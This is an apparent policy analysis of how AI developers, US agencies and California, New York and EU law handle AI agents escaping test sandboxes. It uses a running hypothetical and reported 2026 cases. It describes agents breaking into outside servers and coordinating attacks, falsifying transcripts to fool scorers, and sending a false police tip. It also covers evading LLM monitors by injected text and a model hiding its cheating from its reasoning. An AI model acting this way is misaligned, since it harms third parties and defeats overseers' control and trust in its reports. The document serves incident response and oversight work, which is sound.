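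Each signatory hires its own auditor. Listed companies choose their financial auditors in much the same way, but those auditors work to detailed public standards and answer to a regulator. An AI audit could be anything from a few days examining one system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to mislead the auditor. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January to promote outside audits and develop standards for them. He argues that AI companies shouldn't assess themselves (Fortune, 2026). An auditor that a company selects, pays and can replace is an improvement on self-assessment, though perhaps a smaller one than the word "external" suggests.

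The December timetable doesn't require companies to tell Dogwood, the government or the public about a breach, or to publish their auditors' findings. It also leaves the position of outside evaluators unclear. Irregular, whose test environments had the open internet connections in Anthropic's incidents, didn't sign. Neither did Microsoft or Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments. If Alder had signed and Birch had not, how much the Accord helped in their case would depend on whether Alder's auditor checked its contractors' sandboxes.

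### A pledge from Paris

In November, ten AI companies and six governments backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The governments were Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. They also agreed to disclose their models' risks and to monitor and report on their systems.

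Hugging Face needed an early warning in June, so in this respect the Paris call is more useful than the Accord. But BetaKit reports that it is not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments have not signed.

### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The most ambitious plan is for a permanent organisation. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American body to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He thought the money would have to come mostly from industry, because the work needs expensive computing and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. On 15 September OpenAI said it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google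 Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites sources who said the talks had begun before Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September.

The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They then decided to go ahead without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that they hoped to launch the standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its name was tentative, and the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive.

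The new authority would reportedly do three things:

- set standards for testing models before release
- set standards for reporting safety incidents
- certify outside auditors

The second matters most here, because a common rule could settle whom Alder must tell and when the reporting deadline starts to run. No details of such a rule are public, and the companies have not said what the authority could do to a member that broke it.

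Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. Its rules give a firm 30 calendar days to report certain events, such as a customer's written complaint alleging theft, starting when the firm knew or should have known about them. That starting point would suit test breaches quite well, because a developer couldn't delay the deadline by leaving its logs unread.

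The law also requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. INPO, the nuclear industry's body, also had a regulator's backing. Without government oversight, the AI authority would have neither the law nor a regulator behind it, and a company that disliked a ruling could leave and keep training models.

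An aggregator site claimed that the authority launched in October, but neither the three companies nor any major outlet had confirmed this by early December, so it seems best to treat the authority as still a plan.

### Who should write the rules

The companies can reasonably argue that only they can act soon, because the administration didn't adopt the draft order and its own testing framework is still secret. The companies also know things that regulators don't. OpenAI's engineers have seen how agents turned an ordinary package server into a message board, and could probably write a better standard for such servers than a government committee with no access to the records.

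Their record on speed is mixed, though. The Frontier Model Forum had existed for 20 months before its members signed an information-sharing agreement. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also lists its work with a NIST-led consortium, the Coalition for Secure AI, the Linux Foundation's group on agents and several more. Some of these deal with unrelated matters, such as the origin of images or ways of logging in. Yet this work doesn't seem to have given OpenAI a procedure for an escaped agent by July.

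Critics also doubt that the body could be independent. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Stan also counts the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among the critics. The problem is worst when the body has to judge its founders. If OpenAI waited four weeks to report a breach, a body that depends on OpenAI's money would have to decide whether that was too long. Certification creates a similar conflict, because the companies would be paying the body that decides who may audit them. Seats for outsiders and guaranteed funding for several years would help, as would a government agency with the power to overrule the body.

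Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reports that he accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks which companies will have a say in the rules and who will benefit. Cohere competes with the three companies, so it has its own interest in the answer. But it later signed the Paris call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, which fits his claim that he is more concerned about who writes the rules than about having them.

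This sort of complaint has a basis in competition law. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit filled a standards meeting with new members to vote down rival plastic conduit. The Supreme Court decided in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the standard-setting process didn't shield them from an antitrust claim. An agreement on how to isolate a test network seems unlikely to cause legal trouble. An agreement among the three largest laboratories on when to release models, or on limits like those Pachocki proposed, would be much riskier, because rivals that jointly hold back their products can raise prices and shut out competitors. Government supervision would reduce both the legal risk and the suspicion.

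Even fair rules can favour the largest firms. Google could easily afford months of mandatory large-scale testing, but a company with fifty employees might find it impossible. Notification rules favour large firms much less, because a small laboratory can easily telephone the owner of a server that its agent has entered. Dogwood needs that call just as much regardless of who built the model.

That seems a good reason to separate the jobs. The companies are well placed to write technical standards for sandboxes and circulate warnings about faulty equipment, provided that smaller developers and evaluators like Birch can take part. A body outside the companies' control should receive the incident reports and decide who is fit to audit the companies. Approving auditors has become more urgent because the Accord's six signatories were due to hire theirs by 31 December, and the authority that is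 supposed to certify auditors might not open until 2027.

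## The US government's ten practices for incidents in training and testing

On 16 October 2026, while three of the companies were still planning their standards authority, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes for AI tests. He also reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have happened over the summer, far more than the companies have disclosed.

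The practices build on SP 800-61r3, the general guide to responding to computer security incidents that NIST (2025) finalised in April 2025. The guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, is organised around the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The first three cover ongoing preparation, and the other three deal with the incident itself.

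Many of the October recommendations include the code of a related item in the framework. For example, the recommendation on quickly stopping an agent refers to RS.MI-01, the item on containing incidents. A security team that already checks itself against the framework can therefore reuse some of its records. The recommendation to give agents clear instructions has no code, presumably because ordinary servers don't need instructions about what not to attack.

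### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA count an agent's significant uninstructed actions as an SI control incident only if they compromise an explicit or implicit measure that the operator imposed to set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. An event counts as a near-miss only if it carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming an incident.

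In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or its information, while in a control incident, the source is the AI system. When an agent breaks into Dogwood's server, Birch has a control incident and Dogwood has a cybersecurity incident. An agent can also cause a control incident without breaking into anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment, moving machinery or contacting strangers. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police seems to be an example of contacting strangers, and a company that looked only for break-ins would probably have missed it.

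The definition of a control incident doesn't depend on the agent's motives, although *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) uses the popular word "rogue" for agents that cause one. An agent that misunderstands its task and goes through an open connection can cause a control incident just as easily as one that is trying to deceive its operator.

Suppose Birch runs three more tests on Alder's model. In the first, a technician has left a network connection open by mistake, and the agent uses it to log in to a printing company's control panel. In the second, the agent tries to log in to the panel, but Birch's gateway blocks the request. In the third, the agent reads a web page where a criminal has hidden an instruction to log in to the panel, and follows it.

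| Event | Did the operator or an adversary direct the action? | Did the agent get past the operator's limits? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login through a misconfigured connection | No | Yes | SI control incident |
| Similar attempt, blocked | No | No | Probably a near-miss |
| Login on a criminal's hidden instruction | Yes, the criminal | Yes | Outside the definition |

The second event is harder to classify than it looks in the table. A gateway may refuse thousands of requests a day, most of them harmless attempts to download software, and nobody would learn much from a report on each one. If several other barriers stood behind the gateway, there was little risk of an incident. The event would be a clearer near-miss if only luck had stopped the agent, for instance because the printing company's server happened to be down. One could also argue that it was a full incident, since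 the agent disobeyed Birch's instruction not to contact outside systems. The word "significant" presumably excludes most cases like that, but Birch would have to decide which ones.

The strongest objection to the definition concerns the third event. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar calls the exclusion of such cases a blind spot for organisations that might be attacked. The agencies probably excluded them for a practical reason. Hijacking of an agent by a criminal is a fairly familiar kind of attack, and the remedy is to protect the agent from hostile text, whereas an agent that goes out of bounds by itself may need different training. Separating the two helps people count incidents and look for causes.

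It is much less useful in the first few hours, when Birch knows only that its agent has logged in to a stranger's control panel. Birch can't tell whether anybody instructed the agent until someone has checked everything the agent read. It should therefore stop the agent, save the records and call the printing company before classifying the event. NIST, NSA and CISA also word the exclusion fairly narrowly, saying only that an action directed by an adversary is not the "primary cause" of a control incident. If the hidden instruction asked for one file and the agent then decided to copy the whole customer database, copying the database still looks uninstructed.

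Messages between agents are harder to classify. Many of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face joined in after reading other agents' posts. Those other agents weren't the operator, and if they counted as an adversarial source, much of the best-known test breach so far would fall outside the definition. The agencies' examples of instructed actions are prompt injection (the hidden web page trick) and a deliberately sabotaged model. It seems more sensible to treat cooperating agents as a group that nobody instructed, and the agencies could easily clarify this in a later version.

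### Preparing for an incident and detecting one

The agencies group the ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies don't specify how a company should prove it followed the practices, so the evidence suggested here is what a sceptical auditor could reasonably request.

Practice 1 covers technical controls. Operators should restrict an agent's access and network connections, and map the places where it could leave something behind for later, such as a scheduled program or a note on a shared server. OpenAI's package server was one of these places. NIST, NSA and CISA are particularly concerned about channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring, because it might then keep operating after the test ended. As evidence, Birch could show its map of these channels and the results of trying to use each one.

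Operators should also decide in advance how to respond to particular situations, and have software carry out the response. Birch might have a rule that freezes a machine as soon as it sends traffic to an unlisted address. Such a rule could act within seconds, whereas OpenAI's responders took hours in July. However, a rule that is too sensitive would interrupt many harmless tests. A timed trial would show whether Birch's rule works.

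The agencies want both people and AI systems to attack the controls before anyone relies on them. But operators should use AI systems for this only if stray actions couldn't harm critical systems, because an agent that tests a sandbox by trying to escape might succeed. The agencies list AI-driven testing around critical systems as an area for future work.

Practice 2 concerns the organisation and its staff. An operator should write down what it will treat as an incident or near-miss, run drills, and open a channel through which outsiders can report problems. One way to test whether the channel works is to send a message on a Saturday night and measure how long it takes before someone with the authority to stop a run reads it.

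The operator should also carry out a structured risk assessment before starting a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and begin only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. According to National Law Review, one assessment can cover several runs. That is practical for a developer with thousands of tests, but an assessment of a sealed network could end up covering a later test with internet access, so the signed assessment should state which network settings it covers.

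The practice also includes working with independent auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on small non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, and wonder why they don't use established security firms. OpenAI used both kinds of organization after the Hugging Face breach. That seems sensible, because a security firm is better placed to find a leak in the sandbox, while groups like METR are better placed to study how agents reason.

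Under practice 3, operators should define each agent's security boundary and permitted actions, and monitor for anything outside them. In Birch's original test, the boundary would be the fictional company's twenty machines. The Mitiga executive is right that the agencies left identity off the list of things to monitor, but they were aware of the problem. According to ExecutiveGov, their document refers to NIST IR 8587, a report by NIST and CISA on protecting identity tokens.

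Practice 4 is to protect the monitors. Agents shouldn't be able to reach the monitoring software or its logs, and operators should assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor. For example, if the monitor is a language model, an agent could write a sentence telling it to report that all is well.

Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that it had become normal in the industry to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is too much material for people to read. Johnson reads the guidance as a warning against relying on AI systems alone. The sentences he quotes are about testing the controls, but under the practices for responding to incidents, people should also verify the key facts.

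A tester could check practices 3 and 4 together by using one of Birch's planted passwords without warning the monitoring staff and measuring how long someone takes to act. Birch should also keep a list of its runs and the monitors that covered each one, which would expose gaps like the one in OpenAI's monitoring in July.

### Keeping the evidence and stopping the agent

Under Practice 5, the operator should keep evidence after an incident, including the model's weights, the checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), the test environment, and the sandbox and network logs, as far as the investigation needs them. National Law Review adds to this list any actions and tool calls that the controls rejected, and time-stamped logs that are hard to tamper with and complete enough to reconstruct what each agent did and how it reasoned.

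Training keeps changing a model's weights, so the version that broke out may be gone within days unless someone saved a checkpoint. Investigators may need that exact version to find out whether it would do the same thing again, and earlier checkpoints could help show when the behaviour first appeared. But at two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, and one from which training can resume is larger still. It is reasonable to let operators keep only what the investigation needs, though they have to choose before they know what happened.

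Rejected actions take up much less space and are easy to overlook. If an agent tried forty blocked addresses before it found an open one, the failures suggest it was searching for a way out and didn't find one by accident.

In Birch's test, Alder has the weights, Birch has the sandbox logs and Cedar may have records of the network traffic. Any of them could delete something the others need by following its usual deletion schedule, so Alder and Birch should agree beforehand on who can order everyone to stop deleting. To show later that nobody has altered the records, they could note who copied each file and when, along with a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does. A separate log that the agents can't write to would make it easier to spot falsified transcripts, like some of those from the Hugging Face breach.

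The agencies also recommend having people verify the key facts and cross-checking them with a model from a different family. A second model might make different mistakes than the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that read transcripts for METR and Redwood. Commercial models' safeguards can block this kind of analysis, as Hugging Face found, so an investigator may need an open-weight model or special access from a developer.

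The lawyers in National Law Review point out that keeping all this may conflict with a company's retention schedules and its duties to limit the personal data it holds. They advise companies to resolve the conflict before an incident. Birch could resolve it by keeping a restricted copy of the stolen customer list until the case ends and removing the names from the version its engineers use.

The affected organisations need their logs too, but may not know to keep them. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar writes that companies typically keep such logs for 90 days. He cites Anthropic's statement that its model sent the false police tip on 18 July and that the tip went undetected for 72 days. If Services Australia had used a 90-day limit, its records of the first day of the Medicare breach would have expired on 17 September, two days after its staff confirmed the flaw. The owners of systems in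 Anthropic's earliest incidents might have had no logs left to examine. An operator can reduce this problem by immediately telling the owner which dates' logs to preserve, even if it knows little else yet.

Practice 6 covers stopping the agent. Operators should automatically shut down the runs involved and pause similar agents, because the same model with the same tools may be doing the same thing elsewhere. They should also cancel the credentials the agent obtained, rebuild compromised machines and remove any hidden ways back in. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want shutdown policies to cover unintended activity and monitors that fail or show signs of tampering. So if the monitor stops working, Birch should pause the run even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

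Stopping an agent in a hurry can destroy evidence. If Birch deletes the machine, it ends the attack but also erases the agent's notes. Birch would usually do better to disconnect the machine from the network, freeze it, copy its contents, and then rebuild it.

The operator may also be unable to complete the response alone. It should cancel the credentials it controls, but Dogwood still has to cancel the administrator's password that the agent guessed. The Mitiga executive advises affected companies to cancel such credentials themselves and to look for anything the agent left behind, such as newly authorised apps or changes to their code. Birch has to call Dogwood during the response so that Dogwood can do this in time.

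### When the tests may start again

Practice 7 is about avoiding a restart like OpenAI's in July, when agents were back on the internet within hours. According to National Law Review, an operator should do the following before its agents resume work:

- Rebuild from versions of the weights, harness, machine images and tool settings that it has verified.
- Fix or report the flaws that the agent exploited.
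- Check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work.
- Test whether the improved controls would have caught the incident.
- Record the decision to restart and the remaining risk it has accepted.

The operator should also prepare an after-action report, which explains what happened and what to change.

One way to test the improved controls is to replay the incident. Birch would rerun the commands its agent issued on 10 March in the repaired sandbox, with a dummy server in place of Dogwood's. The mirror should refuse to forward the request, and an alarm should go off. Replaying the recorded commands is more reliable than giving the agent the same task again, because the agent may take a different route the second time.

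But a replay tests only a route Birch already knows about. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew of in July, so its controls might have passed a replay while its agents found another way out. So Birch should also have people who know about the incident try to defeat the new controls in other ways. The results of both tests, with dates and exact settings, would be good evidence that the restart was justified.

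An incident during training can also affect the model itself, because a model rewarded for completing a task by escaping becomes more likely to escape again. The agencies therefore advise "training-safe recovery", which means that the operator's repairs shouldn't reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

For the first part, Alder could remove the affected runs from the training data and go back to a checkpoint from before the model learned from them. The second part is more subtle, because if Alder punished the model whenever it wrote about escaping in its reasoning, the model might stop writing about it and escape anyway. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, and it learned to cheat without mentioning them. To show that it had avoided this, Alder would need to compare the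 model's behaviour before and after the repair, since the absence of escape plans in the model's reasoning would be weak evidence that it had stopped trying to escape.

Senior leaders make the final decision, and Johnson says they should do so only after hearing about the relevant risks. They may not know what their own staff have found, as happened at OpenAI in early July. A signature is weak evidence that a leader heard about the risks unless it comes with the alerts, test results and unresolved doubts the leader saw before signing.

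### Whom the agencies want operators to tell

Practices 8, 9 and 10 make up the reporting stage. It comes last on the list, but National Law Review stresses that operators should report throughout an incident. Birch shouldn't wait to call Dogwood until it has rebuilt its sandbox.

Under Practice 8, operators should notify anyone whose system an agent compromised or exploited, including those whose systems it used only to reach another target. For Anthropic's malicious package, that would seem to include the owners of all 15 systems that ran it. Operators should also share timelines and transcripts with responders at affected organisations, and lessons with model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers. As evidence, an operator could keep each notice and record when it was sent and who confirmed receiving it.

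The Mitiga executive thinks this still leaves affected organisations with little help. By his count, four companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, and he estimates the real number at over 80. About half of the incidents reached somebody outside, he writes, and none of the organisations he lists was training or evaluating the agent that affected it. They may not know what to request or what to do with a transcript. He suggests that companies make themselves easy to contact, collect evidence in their own systems and verify an agent's account of its actions.

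This is good advice for a large company with a security team. A small firm like Dogwood can follow less of it and would probably benefit more from a short companion document listing what to preserve and what information to request from the operator.

Under practice 9, an operator first meets its legal duties to report, including any to CISA or the police. It then voluntarily shares information about control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. While an ordinary report on the Dogwood breach would describe the server and the stolen list, a report to CAISSI should focus on what the agent did without authorisation and why, including why it used the mirror and whether it recognised that Dogwood was real. With enough of these reports, the agencies might notice that models from different companies fail in the same way.

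A company may hesitate to report. If Alder reports a near-miss, the agencies that review its models before release learn that one of the models is good at escaping sandboxes. National Law Review mentions no promise of leniency or confidentiality in return. The agencies could encourage reports by stating how they will use the information and who will see it.

Practice 10 covers disclosure to the public, and the two main summaries of it differ. The Vanguard USA describes a recommendation to share details where appropriate, "as early as feasible". National Law Review describes sharing them when and where required, within the applicable timelines, and adds that an independent third-party forensic audit is advisable. Under National Law Review's version, a company with no legal duty to publish could follow the practice without disclosing an incident. The Vanguard USA's version would put more pressure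 on it to disclose, but Alder could still decide that publication wasn't appropriate.

### What each company decides for itself

As the agencies and the lawyers describe them, none of the practices sets a deadline in hours or days for a voluntary notice. There is also no common severity scale. Operators should write their own, and NIST, NSA and CISA list "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work. Alder could therefore rate the Dogwood breach 2 out of 5 while a rival rated a nearly identical case 4. The table shows what the agencies advise on the main questions and what remains for the operator to decide.

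| Question | What the agencies advise | What the operator decides |
|---|---|---|
| When to report | Meet legal deadlines; tell the public as early as feasible | The time limit for a voluntary notice and the event that starts the clock |
| How serious the incident is | Consider the agent's actions and their effect on systems | The scale, the cut-off points and the meaning of "significant" |
| What to report | Timelines and transcripts for affected parties; unauthorised actions and their explanation for the government | The format, the level of detail and what to leave out |
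| What evidence to keep | Whatever the investigation needs | How many copies to keep and for how long |
| When to restart | Check the controls and obtain senior leaders' approval | How much risk to accept |
| Who verifies all this | Work with independent auditors | The choice of auditor, its access and whether to publish its findings |

Some of this freedom is sensible. A company that runs short tests on isolated machines doesn't need the same drills as one that trains thousands of agents with internet access, and the agencies expect technical methods to keep changing. But these differences don't justify the missing time limit, because Alder can call Dogwood within a day of discovering the breach, whatever kind of model it has built.

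The practices are expressly not legal or compliance guidance, but they may still have some legal effect. The lawyers in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and used its AI systems reasonably. If Dogwood sued Birch for negligence, it could argue that the government had recommended strict network limits and that Birch had ignored the advice. Showing that few evaluators followed the advice wouldn't necessarily protect Birch. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm, partly because its tugs had no working radios, even though the industry had no general custom of carrying them.

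The lawyers also expect the new definitions to appear in contracts, in insurers' questionnaires and in the documents that each side demands in a lawsuit. This could happen sooner than a court ruling, because an insurer can ask Birch how many control incidents and near-misses it had last year. Birch would then need a consistent way to count them. The lawyers recommend checking contracts for terms on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and compensation. Birch's contract with Alder, for example, might forbid it to send Dogwood the transcript it should share under practice 8.

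The lawyers also point out that the agencies don't mention legal privilege, which lets a company withhold some communications with its lawyers, and some material prepared for a lawsuit, from its opponent. A frank after-action report would help Birch fix its sandbox, but it would also be very useful to Dogwood in court. The lawyers suggest conducting investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, but this doesn't always keep a report privileged. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give a security firm's report on its data breach to customers who were suing it. A law firm had arranged the work, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar report anyway.

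Companies may respond by writing less down or by sending everything through their lawyers, which would slow the notices that practices 8 to 10 are supposed to encourage. Birch could reduce this risk by keeping a factual timeline for sharing, separate from its lawyers' assessment of who was at fault. It would be better still if Congress protected incident reports as it protects the NTSB's accident reports, but the agencies can't create that protection through voluntary guidance.

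### NIST's plans for further guidance

The October document is labelled version 1.0, and NIST set out plans for more guidance in the internal report that followed its May workshop. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update SP 800-61 for AI, possibly in two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that may cause harm. The hidden web page would probably belong in Part A, and an agent that left its sandbox by itself in Part B. NIST has committed less firmly to Part B, which is unfortunate because existing guidance offers the least help with those incidents.

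NIST also plans to study how logging should change, which could lead to an update of SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs. The work would cover events in a model's life cycle and forensic evidence, so it might clarify some details that practice 5 leaves open, such as which records to keep and in what format. A separate effort would examine what AI incident reports should contain and how organisations should share them.

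Two groups are to help with this work. Task Group 8 of NIST's AI consortium covers agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment, and brings together organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. MeriTalk says NIST still plans to convene it, but ExecutiveGov reports that its members had already commented on the October practices. The second group, a "community of interest" on incident management, would exchange lessons and run exercises. It may suit organisations like Dogwood better, since they build no agents but may have to deal with someone else's.

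NIST has set no deadlines for any of this, and no draft of the new SP 800-61 seems to have appeared by early December. The workshop report mentions a separate document of voluntary principles for agents that go beyond their intended task during training and evaluation. The October practices match that description, so they appear to be the first item on the list that NIST has finished.

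## What the law requires companies to report

The October practices advise operators to meet their legal duties before they report anything voluntarily, but few legal duties apply to a test breach. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, find that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report such a breach. California has a reporting law in force, New York and Illinois will each have one from the start of 2027, and the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". Legislators wrote these laws mainly to cover deaths and large-scale damage, so they are hard to apply to a break-in that injures nobody.

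The duties are also new. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

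That definition covers four kinds of event.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No, because the agents attacked another company's servers and injured nobody |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No, because the damage was far too small |
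| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, because OpenAI lost control but nobody suffered an injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law also lists ways the model might do this, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both in July, but the consequences were far below the law's thresholds.

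Only the clause on deception might apply. Some of the agents falsified their transcripts, and many aimed to fool a check they believed the scorer would run. The clause excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it, but that exclusion probably doesn't cover OpenAI's test, which measured hacking. However, the falsifications were small, and OpenAI maintains that none of them affected the logs its monitors see. It is also debatable whether the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack nobody ordered seems fairly good evidence that it did, but SB 53 provides no way to measure the increase in risk.

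Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition, which seems right, though some may have met it. The published accounts of Anthropic's three incidents and the Medicare breach don't describe models deceiving their developers, so those cases fit the definition less well than the Hugging Face case does. A false tip to the police could easily lead to an injury, but there is no public report that the one in Philadelphia did. In each of these cases, a company that wants to avoid reporting has a reasonable argument against it.

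The deception clause also makes it hard to say when the 15 days begin. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, so a count from that date would end on 4 August. But METR and Redwood didn't agree terms with the company until 29 July, and they published their findings on the falsified transcripts on 26 August. If the breach is reportable because of the deception, OpenAI could argue that it discovered a reportable incident only when someone had read enough transcripts to find the deception.

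SB 53 puts the reporting duty on developers, so Birch would have none. A Birch engineer could find the breach and tell no one for a month, and during that time Alder might not know there was anything to report. Dogwood could report the incident itself, because the Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for the public, as well as developers, to report, though Dogwood would first have to work out that an AI model had caused the breach.

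The public may learn little from these reports. Californians can't obtain them through public records requests, and the office's annual summaries, which start in 2027, will contain only anonymised and combined information. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report.

SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, models that get round oversight, and the state can penalise them for not following it. An official might learn from the summaries that a company's sandboxes were weak, but a developer could write one without listing any break-ins.

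New York came close to adopting a more useful definition in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025. That version covered events in which a model autonomously did something other than what a user had requested, or in which technical or administrative controls critically failed, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face breach would have fitted this definition quite well, because OpenAI's containment failed and the agents chose a target nobody had given them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

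New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. Both laws shorten the reporting window to 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta find that the laws define a reportable incident in essentially the same way as California. The two states will therefore get faster reports of the same rare events. Neither law was in force during the 2026 breaches.

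Under New York's bill of June 2025, the reporting period began when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. When Hochul announced the final agreement, her office described the period as 72 hours from "determining that an incident occurred". That wording would let a company delay its own deadline by putting off that determination, as in the Dogwood example. A test based on reasonable belief is stricter and seems better.

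Companies can choose when to tell the public about incidents. Google disclosed the three break-ins by its Gemini model after nearly two months, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

### What counts as serious in the EU

The EU's reporting duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires the provider to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The provider reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days.

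Article 73 of the Act creates a separate duty to report incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers only that duty, so it doesn't settle what a developer must report after a breach during a test.

Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it causes at least one of these outcomes, directly or indirectly:

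- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face breach killed nobody, and there is no sign that it irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. It might have infringed fundamental rights if the agents had taken Europeans' personal data, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right, but the public accounts describe stolen credentials, code and some internal data. Cancelling credentials and cleaning up servers costs money, though a court might not consider that serious harm to property. The word "indirectly" makes the EU definition broader than California's, but the breach still does not clearly meet it. DLA Piper adds that many of the terms are vague or undefined, and that industry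 has complained about the confusion this causes.

The Commission reads the definition more broadly. Its guidelines on general-purpose models count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and these would almost certainly include an attack that gave agents administrator-level control of a company's servers. However, as Fischer and Presta point out, the guidelines aren't binding. A developer could rely on the text of the Act alone, decide not to report such an attack, and defend that decision in court.

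That would be harder for a company that has signed the EU's code of practice. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

The code replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

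| What the incident led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The five-day rule is the clearest written deadline for a breach like the one at Hugging Face, and it seems fairly well designed. A company must file within five days even if it doesn't yet know the cause, send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that. For OpenAI, the five days would have run from 20 to 25 July.

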